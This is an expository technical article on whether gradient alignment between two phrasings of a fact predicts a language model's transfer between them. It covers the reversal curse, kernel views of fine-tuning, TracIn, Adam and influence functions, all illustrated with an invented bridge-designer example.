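# Gradient alignment as a predictor of whether a language model generalises a fact from one phrasing to another

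## Facts, phrasings and loss gradients

Gradient alignment measures how far two training examples push a neural network's parameters in the same direction. Researchers have used it to study why a large language model that has learned a fact from one sentence can sometimes produce it when asked in different words and sometimes can't. If two phrasings of a fact require similar changes to the model, learning one should help with the other. This is plausible but may not hold in practice, so it needs testing.

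### Loss, gradient, training step

The fact that Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge is invented, so no model can have already been trained on it. A language model receives the sentence "Orla Venn is the designer of the Kestrel Bridge" as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

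The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a whole text, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, it is the sum over all positions:

$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the text and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Suppose that after "Orla Venn is the designer of the" the model gives "Kestrel" a probability of one in a thousand. That token then adds 6.9 to the loss. At one in a hundred it would add 4.6, and at near certainty almost nothing. The words "is the designer of" add to the loss as well, although they carry little of the fact, so an experimenter may prefer to count only the tokens of "Kestrel Bridge".

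The loss gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It holds one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, write it as

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta)$$

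with $\eta$ for the step size. After one small step on the Venn sentence, the model finds that sentence a bit less surprising. Pre-training consists of a vast number of such steps on general text. Fine-tuning means taking more of them, on a much smaller and more selective dataset, with a model that has already gone through pre-training.

Each phrasing of the fact has its own loss and gradient, but all the losses depend on the same parameters. A gradient step on the Venn sentence therefore also changes the model's predictions on other texts, including questions about the bridge. The source example is the phrasing in the training data, and the target example is the phrasing on which the experimenter measures the effect. Cross-phrasing transfer is how much training on the source improves the model's performance on the target.

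One can measure that improvement by the loss or by the model's answers, and the two can give different results. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to a question, "Kestrel", from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the loss on that token halves, but the model will still almost certainly answer incorrectly.

### Kinds of rewording

| Phrasing | Example |
|---|---|
| Original statement | Orla Venn is the designer of the Kestrel Bridge. |
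| Paraphrase | Orla Venn drew up the design of the Kestrel Bridge. |
| Question with its answer | Which bridge did Orla Venn design? The Kestrel Bridge. |
| Reversed order | The designer of the Kestrel Bridge is Orla Venn. |
| Another language | Orla Venn a conçu le pont Kestrel. |

These kinds can combine. "Who designed the Kestrel Bridge?" is both a question and a reversal, since the model has to produce the designer's name when given the bridge. A model that fails on it may have trouble with questions, with the reversed order, or with both, so a careful experiment varies one at a time.

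Reversing a fact also requires inverting the relation, not just swapping two names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal through the inverse relation, so if A stands in relation R to B, the reversed phrasing must put B in the inverse relation to A. "Orla Venn is an engineer" has no useful reversal because many people are engineers. A model that answered "Orla Venn" whenever it was asked for an engineer would have learned something false.

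An implication of a fact is a different fact. If Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge, and the bridge stands in a town called Norvik, then she designed a bridge in Norvik, but drawing that conclusion requires knowing where the bridge is. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas give a similar example, in which "Bob works at Best Buy" implies that Bob works at an electronics store, provided one knows what Best Buy sells. As a rough test, two sentences phrase the same fact if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. If the second could be true while the first is false, it is at most an implication, and a model's failure to produce it may not be evidence of how the model handles wording.

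In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities into the ordinary training data of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model. At each training step, they measured the probability of key phrases in the exact wording, in paraphrases, and in sentences that required combining several statements from the passage. An encounter with a passage raised the probability most in the exact wording, less in paraphrases, and least in the sentences that required combining statements. These gains faded as training moved on to other text. When each encounter used a fresh rewording of the passage instead of the same text, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost vanished. So some of what a model learns from even a single encounter transfers to paraphrases, and how much transfers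 depends on how the training data present the fact.

### Statements first, questions later

The drop can be far steeper when the phrasing changes from a statement to a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on these biographies until it could reproduce the details almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half.

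The model had memorised those people's biographies and had seen plenty of examples of how the questions work, but it answered 9.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy was highest for birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name in the biographies.

When Allen-Zhu and Li instead mixed the biographies and questions from the start, again leaving out the questions about half of the people, the model answered 86.6% of the missing questions correctly. (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) quote this result as 88.6% in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*.) The mixture was somewhat artificial, since questions made up 80% of it. But Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues also found an advantage in larger, pre-trained models. When they fine-tuned three models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on similar data, mixed training was ahead by more than 38 percentage points, which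 they attribute to gradients that agree across the two formats.

Varied wording also helps in the statements-first regime, where using five differently worded and reshuffled biographies per person raised accuracy after question training from 9.7% to 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that adding French translations brought accuracy to about 40%.

To see why rewording mattered so much, they checked at which point in a biography the model's internal state already contained the employer. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the state contained almost no information about the employer until the words just before it appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, which are missing from a question that gives only the name of an invented person, such as Anya Briar Forger. When the model was trained on varied biographies, its internal state contained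 the employer as soon as it had read the person's name.

They also found that varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others. When each person in one group had a single biography, the model scored 4.4% on questions about them. They then added a second group of 100,000 people, with five varied biographies each, and included training questions only about this second group. Accuracy on the first group rose to 86.8%, although its biographies and test questions hadn't changed. So whether a model generalises from a statement to a question doesn't depend only on the two texts, and a predictor that compares only their words would make the same prediction both times. Gradients could differ between the two cases, because they also depend on the state of the model.

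### The reversal curse

Transfer can fail badly when a fact's name and description swap places. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They divided these facts into three sets of 30. The first set always gave the name before the description, and the second always gave the description first. The third gave both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all three sets, then tested them with prompts that were not in the training data.

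| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(Exact matches are easier to get with a name than with a whole description, which partly explains the 50%.)

Accuracy can stay near zero even if a model has improved slightly, so for the facts with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the description made the correct name more likely than a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in twelve fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. With only thirty facts, the test could miss a slight effect, but there is little sign of one, since the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs.

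The models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, but they fail to learn the reversal when training on the statement changes their parameters. Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. Training on "Orla Venn is the designer of the Kestrel Bridge" makes the model more likely to produce "Kestrel Bridge" after "Orla Venn". Nothing in that loss depends on producing "Orla Venn" from "Kestrel Bridge", so they call the update "myopic". They also cite independent evidence from influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example more weight would change a model's output. Examples in the matching order have far more estimated influence than examples in the reverse order.

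These findings still hold for models that learn a fact by fine-tuning in one order only. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the correct name against three wrong ones, so guessing would give about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the same model was almost perfect. The one partial exception was a richer dataset of interlocking facts, where fine-tuning gave reversals somewhat above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that related facts let the model reach the answer indirectly.

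In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), Gemma-3 4B scored close to 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training, even though the data showed many other facts in both directions. Training it instead to reconstruct sentences with parts blanked out raised accuracy to 45.0% on the invented celebrities. If the blanks never covered the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell back to 0%, which fits the myopic-update account well.

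In the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026, the curse is much milder, at least on ordinary facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if it followed the order of the Wikipedia passage. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. There was no reversal penalty in multiple choice. Rephrasing that kept the order made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

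These figures don't contradict the near-zero ones, because the commercial models may have been trained on the reversed sentences too. Nobody outside the companies knows which orders appeared in the pre-training data, but a well-known fact probably appeared in both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found that training on both orders made forward and reversed accuracy nearly equal.

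### A number from two gradients

Transfer between phrasings thus ranges from undetectable to nearly complete, and the same pair of phrasings can show either result depending on the model's other training. Predicting the outcome before the training run would be useful.

Gradient alignment is a proposed predictor of which rewordings a model will handle after training on a source example. Before that training, we compute the gradient of the model's loss on the source and on the target. The inner product of the two gradients is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Dividing it by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Either number can serve as the gradient alignment of the pair.

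Alignment must be measured before the model starts learning to transfer, because gradients that line up during that learning may only accompany the transfer. Even a correct forecast would leave open whether alignment causes transfer. A score might also correctly rank paraphrases above reversals on average without identifying which paraphrase of the Venn sentence will fail. Predicting the average ranking is less impressive than predicting individual failures, since anyone who has read Berglund and colleagues can do it without computing gradients.

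## What a training step on one phrasing does to the loss on another

After a small enough training step on one phrasing, the loss on another changes approximately in proportion to the inner product of the two phrasings' loss gradients. This makes the inner product a natural candidate for predicting transfer. But fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with an optimiser that doesn't follow the plain gradient, so this approximation needs several corrections.

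### One small step

A gradient step on the source example moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{src}}$, where $g_{\text{src}}$ is the source's loss gradient. Taylor's theorem expresses the target's loss at the new point through its derivatives at the old one:

$$L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{src}}) = L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{src}}^\top H_{\text{tgt}}\, g_{\text{src}} + \dots$$

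Here $g_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target's loss gradient. $H_{\text{tgt}}$ is the Hessian of the target's loss, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Keeping only the inner-product term gives the first-order estimate:

$$\Delta L_{\text{tgt}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}}$$

The target's loss should fall if the inner product is positive and rise if it is negative. The error in the estimated change shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving a small step halves the estimate but cuts its error to about a quarter. If the target's loss curves upwards along the step, it ends up higher than estimated.

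The same formula covers the source's own improvement, which is $\eta$ times the squared length of its gradient. The share of that improvement that reaches the target is therefore

$$\frac{g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}}}{\|g_{\text{src}}\|^2} = \cos(g_{\text{tgt}}, g_{\text{src}}) \times \frac{\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|}{\|g_{\text{src}}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals the ratio of the paraphrase's loss reduction to the source's only when the two gradients have the same length. If the model already predicts the paraphrase well, the paraphrase's gradient is tiny, so its loss can barely fall even when the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

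The inner product of the two gradients is the same in either order, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states this symmetry as a theorem about one-step learning. From the same starting parameters, a small step on the statement about Orla Venn should lower the loss on the question by as much as a step on the question lowers the loss on the statement. If training on statements helps with questions more than the reverse, the cause must be something the estimate leaves out, such as curvature, later steps or the optimiser.

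Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, used this relation to study generalisation. They call a network stiff between two examples if a small gradient step on one also lowers the loss on the other. In the limit of very small steps, this is the same as the two gradients having a positive inner product. They average either the sign of that product or the cosine similarity of the gradients over many pairs of examples.

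The inner product and the loss change are mathematically equivalent in the limit of small steps, so comparing them after one tiny step only tests whether the code is correct. Whether alignment at the start predicts the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run is a much harder, empirical question.

To measure stiffness, Fort and colleagues trained a network to a chosen stage, froze it and computed gradients for pairs of examples. Pairs of images from the same class were stiff for most of training. In a network trained to sort images into 100 classes, stiffness was also higher than average between classes from the same broader group, although the training labels did not include the groups. Once the networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class.

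They found something similar in BERT, an early transformer language model, while fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Stiffness started high within a class and negative between classes, and both moved towards zero. They recorded all these curves during training, so they show only that alignment accompanies generalisation.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has to choose among three bridges, Kestrel, Heron and Marsh. It represents each phrasing by three features. The first is 1 if the text names Orla Venn, and the other two show which wording is used. "Orla Venn is the designer of the…" becomes $(1,1,0)$, and "Orla Venn drew up the design of the…" becomes $(1,0,1)$. The model multiplies the features by a table of nine weights to get a score for each bridge. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating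 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

With all weights at zero, every bridge has probability 1/3. The residual, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, is $r = (-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ for both phrasings, since Kestrel is correct in both. In this model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight between feature $j$ and bridge $i$ is simply $r_i x_j$. The inner product of the gradients therefore splits into feature overlap times residual agreement:

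$$g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}} = (x_{\text{tgt}} \cdot x_{\text{src}})\,(r_{\text{tgt}} \cdot r_{\text{src}}) = 1 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 0.667$$

The overlap is 1 because the phrasings share only the subject. Each gradient has a squared length of $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, so the cosine similarity is 0.5. The exact change in loss is easy to compute in this model, so it can be compared with the estimate.

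| Step size | Loss drop, first-order estimate | With the curvature term | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0667 | 0.0656 | 0.0655 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a step of 0.1, the estimate is off by less than 2%. For a step of 3, it is twice the true figure and larger than any possible drop, since the target's loss starts at $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) and can't go below zero. Adding the curvature term brings the estimate for the largest step close to the true figure, but only by luck, as adding the next term of the series would change it to 0.67.

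Now suppose the target falsely names the Heron Bridge as the one whose design Orla Venn drew up. The feature overlap is still 1, but the inner product of the residuals is now $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so a step on the true statement raises the loss on the false one, as it should. Two texts can therefore have negative alignment even when they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words.

A related measure, local elasticity, doesn't capture this difference. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, define a version for classifiers that divides the change a step on the source makes to the model's predicted probabilities on the target by the change it makes to those on the source. They measure both changes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the bridge model,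 a step of 0.1 gives a ratio of about a quarter whether the target's correct answer is Kestrel or Heron, because the formula doesn't use that answer. The ratio therefore measures the relative size of the step's effect on the target, but not whether the step lowers the loss there.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses a similar toy model with several source examples. Each of the four training examples has one feature of its own and one that all four share. In the average gradient, the shared feature's component is four times as large as that of any unshared feature. Training therefore mostly adjusts the shared weight, and the loss also falls on a fifth example that was not in the training data. Without an informative shared feature, the model can still fit the four training examples, but the loss on the fifth does not fall.

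Training on several paraphrases of one fact might reinforce what they have in common and dilute what is specific to each wording. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that five varied biographies per person helped far more than one, though other explanations are possible.

### Deep networks and the neural tangent kernel

A deep network has no fixed list of features, but its gradient factors in much the same way. Let $z(x;\theta)$ be the network's logits, the scores that it gives to every token in the vocabulary before the softmax. For a single predicted token, the chain rule gives

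$$\nabla_\theta L = J(x)^\top r(x)$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter, and $r(x)$ is again the residual. The inner product of two loss gradients becomes

$$g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot g_{\text{src}} = r_{\text{tgt}}^\top \left( J_{\text{tgt}} J_{\text{src}}^\top \right) r_{\text{src}}$$

The matrix in the middle is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry measures how much an update to one token's score in the source context moves a given token's score in the target context. In the bridge model, this matrix is the feature overlap times the identity matrix, so updating Kestrel's score in one phrasing moves only Kestrel's score in the other. In a transformer, any entry can be non-zero. Phrasings with several tokens have a residual at each position, and the full inner product sums the contributions from every pair of positions.

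The factoring also gives a rough account of the reversal curse. The correct next token after "Orla Venn is the designer of the…" is "Kestrel", while in the reversed phrasing it is "Orla". If a model gave 50,000 tokens equal probability, the inner product of two residuals would be −0.00002 when their correct tokens differed and almost exactly 1 when they were the same. With a kernel as simple as the bridge model's, a step on one order would therefore barely change the loss on the other, even if the two contexts shared features. This agrees with the "myopic" updates that Berglund and colleagues suggested. A transformer's kernel could in principle connect the two names, so whether it does has to be measured.

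*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) builds a framework for analysing fine-tuning on a closely related factoring. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses for the first token of a response, it reads

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{tgt}}) \approx -\eta\, A(x_{\text{tgt}})\, K(x_{\text{tgt}}, x_{\text{src}})\, r(x_{\text{src}})$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities, $K$ is the kernel and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The error is again of order $\eta^2$. For the correct token, this is the first-order estimate with its sign reversed. But the formula also covers every other token, which matters if the experimenter scores answers instead of losses. A step that makes "Kestrel" more likely may make "Heron" more likely still, and then the target's loss improves while the model's answer stays wrong.

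### When fine-tuning behaves like a fixed kernel

The kernel depends on the parameters, so in general it changes during training. If it stayed constant, one measurement before training would be enough for every later step, and only the residuals would need updating. The kernel is constant in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights. A pretrained language model meets neither condition, because its width is finite and its starting weights are not random.

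Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how close fine-tuning comes to this ideal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. For each task they drew five small training sets, with either 16 or 64 examples per label. They also fitted a purely linear model to the same data, using the gradients of the pretrained network's outputs as its features. By their criteria, fine-tuning behaved like a kernel if it met three conditions:

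- The linear model reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- A first-order expansion around the pretrained parameters recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's average relative change during fine-tuning stayed below 2.0.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met these conditions. On film-review sentiment (SST-2) with 16 examples per label, ordinary gradient descent reached 89.0% and the kernel model 88.3%. Classifying questions by type (TREC) did not consistently meet them, with figures of 80.3% and 56.0%. The three tasks that test whether one text follows from or answers another (MNLI, SNLI and QNLI) also failed to show consistent kernel behaviour, as did classifying the polarity of short opinions (MPQA). Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the last two are lenient, so "kernel behaviour" here means a fairly loose resemblance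 to the kernel model.

When the researchers used a prompt to turn a task into filling in a natural blank ("It was ___."), the kernel model came within about 3 percentage points of fine-tuning on tasks where it trailed by up to 16 points without a prompt. They suspect that the failures come from unnatural prompts, such as the one for TREC, which was little more than a colon. This fits their proof that very wide models show kernel behaviour if widening the pretrained model would drive its residuals on the task towards zero before any fine-tuning. Roughly, a model that can already nearly do the task needs to change only slightly.

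An invented fact doesn't meet this condition. A pretrained model of any width has no information about who designed the Kestrel Bridge, so its residual on that fact stays large until it is trained on the fact. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the kernel stays fixed while a model learns new facts, and the experiments covered only classification with one masked language model.

More recent measurements on larger models are encouraging but concern similar tasks. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on financial sentiment. Each kernel's overall size changed, but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. However, this similarity is computed over the whole matrix, so if most entries are large, the entry that links one statement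 to one question could double without visibly changing the similarity.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found that the weights of LLaMA-3-8B changed by less than 0.011 on average during fine-tuning. They take this as support for the kernel view, but small weight changes can still alter the gradients. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable if the network is wide enough, but this doesn't guarantee stability for any particular model.

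How one fine-tunes matters too. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. When the model was learning to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between its outputs and those of its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, at almost no cost in accuracy. On film-review sentiment, a very weak penalty actually widened the gap, from 2.79 to 3.40, and only strong ones narrowed it. (The strongest brought it down to 1.71, at some cost in accuracy.)

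The assumption of a fixed kernel is harder to defend when a model is trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li greatly improved a model's answers about one group of people by adding varied biographies of other people. With a fixed kernel, the added biographies couldn't have strengthened the link between a person's biography and the question about that person. It is much more likely that the extra data changed the model's internal features, and the kernel with them.

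### Adding up many steps

Even with a fixed kernel, an estimate made before training becomes inaccurate over a long run because the residuals shrink. In the bridge model, thirty steps of 0.1 on the source, the same total step size as one step of 3, lower the target's loss by 0.67. Multiplying the starting estimate by thirty gives an estimated drop of 2.0, but recomputing the estimate before every step and adding the results gives 0.68.

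TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does this sum for real training runs. It starts from simple bookkeeping. If each training step uses one example, we can credit that example with whatever the step does to the target's loss. The credits of all the examples then add up to exactly the total fall in the target's loss between the start and end of training. Replacing each credit with its first-order estimate gives

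$$\text{TracIn}(\text{src}, \text{tgt}) = \sum_{k:\ \text{step } k \text{ uses src}} \eta_k\; g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_k) \cdot g_{\text{src}}(\theta_k)$$

When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each of them gets its own inner product divided by $b$.

Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 100 test images. Across individual training steps, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.978. This validates the estimate for single steps, using gradients from the same step, but it is little evidence that a score computed before training would be accurate.

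Recomputing gradients at every step of a long run would be far too expensive. The practical version uses only $m$ saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from different points in the run:

$$\text{TracInCP}(\text{src}, \text{tgt}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta_i\; g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_i) \cdot g_{\text{src}}(\theta_i)$$

In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula also works for a source that was not in the training data, in which case the score estimates what the source would have contributed if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

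But the checkpoints don't exist until someone has trained the model, and they depend on the training data. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *LESS*, where they wanted to choose fine-tuning data by its estimated influence. They first trained briefly on a random 5% of the data, then used the checkpoints from that run to score the rest. For cross-phrasing transfer, a TracIn sum over the actual run can show where an improvement came from, but only after training. To predict transfer before training, an experimenter has only the gradients at the starting parameters or those from a preliminary run like the one in *LESS*.

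### Adam's rescaled steps

The sum still assumes plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It moves each parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients are always small can therefore move as far as one whose gradients are large.

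The Taylor expansion itself holds for any small step, whatever its direction. Xia and colleagues therefore replace the source gradient with Adam's actual update $\Gamma_{\text{src}}$ and leave the target gradient as it is:

$$\Delta L_{\text{tgt}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \Gamma_{\text{src}}$$

Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent can reverse the prediction. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a source gradient of $(1.0, 0.1)$ and a target gradient of $(0.2, -1.0)$. Their inner product is 0.1, so an ordinary gradient step on the source would help the target slightly. Early in training, as Malladi and colleagues explain, Adam's update is close to the sign of each gradient coordinate, which for the source is $(1, 1)$. The inner product with the target gradient is then −0.8, so a step on the source would harm the target. The effect is also no longer symmetric. The target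 gradient has signs $(1, -1)$, whose inner product with the source gradient is 0.9, so a step on the target would help the source.

Adam's update depends on earlier examples as well as the source, because it uses running averages from past steps. Xia and colleagues took those averages from their warm-up run.

They also replaced the inner product with cosine similarity. They average the loss over the tokens of a response, and longer responses tend to produce smaller gradients. The plain inner product therefore favoured short training examples, and selecting data with it gave markedly worse results. The same problem could arise when the answer to one phrasing is two words and the answer to another is a full sentence. Cosine similarity removes this bias, but it also discards the size of the expected improvement, which the first-order estimate needs.

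### Influence functions

TracIn and the Adam version follow the steps of training. Influence functions instead work from the finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from classical statistics to modern machine learning. For the effect on the target's loss, the formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(\text{src}, \text{tgt}) = -\,g_{\text{tgt}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{src}}$$

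where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole training set, and both gradients come from the finished model. A negative value means that giving the source more weight would lower the target's loss. If $H$ were the identity matrix, this would be the plain inner product with a minus sign.

The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on those examples, retraining would mostly undo the move, so $H^{-1}$ shrinks that direction's contribution. The source can shift the model much further in directions that the other examples hardly constrain.

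Koh and Liang show the difference the Hessian makes in a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative feature overlap. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 therefore appears to help the model recognise a given 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. Including the Hessian shows that many of the 7s are harmful. On a similar classifier for all ten digits, the predicted effects closely matched what happened when they removed individual images and retrained.

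The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, so Koh and Liang use a convex approximation of the loss around the parameters that training reached. For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian is also far too large to store or invert. They work instead with products of the Hessian and a vector, which take much less computation.

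Pruthi and colleagues object that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example and retraining, and removing one of several near-copies may change almost nothing, even if the copies together taught the model the fact. For example, if a training set states in thirty different wordings that Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge, each wording could have a negligible influence on a question about who designed it, while TracIn would credit every wording with the steps in which it lowered the loss on that question.

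## Setting up the test: gradients, outcomes and comparison pairs

Testing whether gradient alignment predicts transfer between phrasings requires an alignment score for each pair of phrasings, a measure of how much the model improves on one phrasing after training on the other, and comparison pairs that can reveal when a score is high for the wrong reason. The choices made in setting up each of these can change the result.

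### Which tokens to count

The source gradient should come from the loss that training will minimise, and the target gradient from the loss that the experimenter will use to measure improvement. Otherwise the first-order estimate applies to a different experiment. If a model trains on whole statements and is then tested on questions, the source loss should include every token of the statement, but the target loss only the tokens of the answer.

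Computing the loss over the whole target sentence can make the gradients align without any useful transfer. Training on "Orla Venn is the designer of the Kestrel Bridge" makes "Kestrel Bridge" more likely after "the designer of the". The reversed sentence, "The designer of the Kestrel Bridge is Orla Venn", contains the same run of words, so its total loss will probably fall too, even if the model is no better at producing "Orla Venn". Computing the loss only on the name "Orla Venn" avoids this problem.

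Published experiments differ in which tokens they use. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses only the answer tokens because it studies instruction tuning, in which the loss covers only the response. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) averages over all the tokens, which matches how the models were trained.

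### Which parameters to include

The inner product is a sum over parameters, so leaving out a layer omits its contribution to the estimated change in loss. The full gradient is therefore the natural default, but for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single gradient takes up about 4.7 gigabytes.

The cheapest shortcut uses only the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state $h$ into logits. For a single predicted token with residual $r$, the gradient of that matrix is $r h^\top$, so the inner product for two phrasings is

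$$(r_{\text{tgt}} \cdot r_{\text{src}})\,(h_{\text{tgt}} \cdot h_{\text{src}})$$

This is the formula from the bridge model with hidden states as the features, and it needs no backward pass through the network. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well it replaces the full gradient when choosing fine-tuning data. For 20 model-task combinations, they ranked up to 3,000 training examples by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the task's. The rankings from the output layer and from the full gradient had a median correlation of only 0.52. Including the gradients of the last half of the model's blocks raised the median to 0.65.

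The output layer is particularly unsuitable for reversals, because the residuals have an inner product near zero, which keeps this score close to zero regardless of the other layers.

Kim and colleagues instead leave out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that shared words in the answers can't raise the similarity by themselves. This makes sense for testing whether the rest of the network processes two texts similarly. But if training will update those tables, the score omits part of its effect, so it is safer to report the alignment both with and without them.

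One could also compare hidden states instead of gradients, but these show how the model represents a text, not how a training step on it would change the model. The hidden state after "Orla Venn is the designer of the" is the same whether the training text continues with "Kestrel" or "Heron", although training on the two continuations would move the parameters in opposing directions.

### Full gradients or random projections

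A random projection shortens the gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the gradient has coordinates. Inner products between the shortened vectors approximate those between the original gradients. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) project onto 8,192 dimensions, which they divide among the layers in proportion to gradient size. Kim and colleagues use 16,384 dimensions.

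For nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in the cosine similarity is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.011 and 0.008 in these two cases. This error doesn't matter when comparing 0.5 with 0.1, but it matters a lot when comparing 0.01 with 0.02, and difficult rewordings could well have similarities that small.

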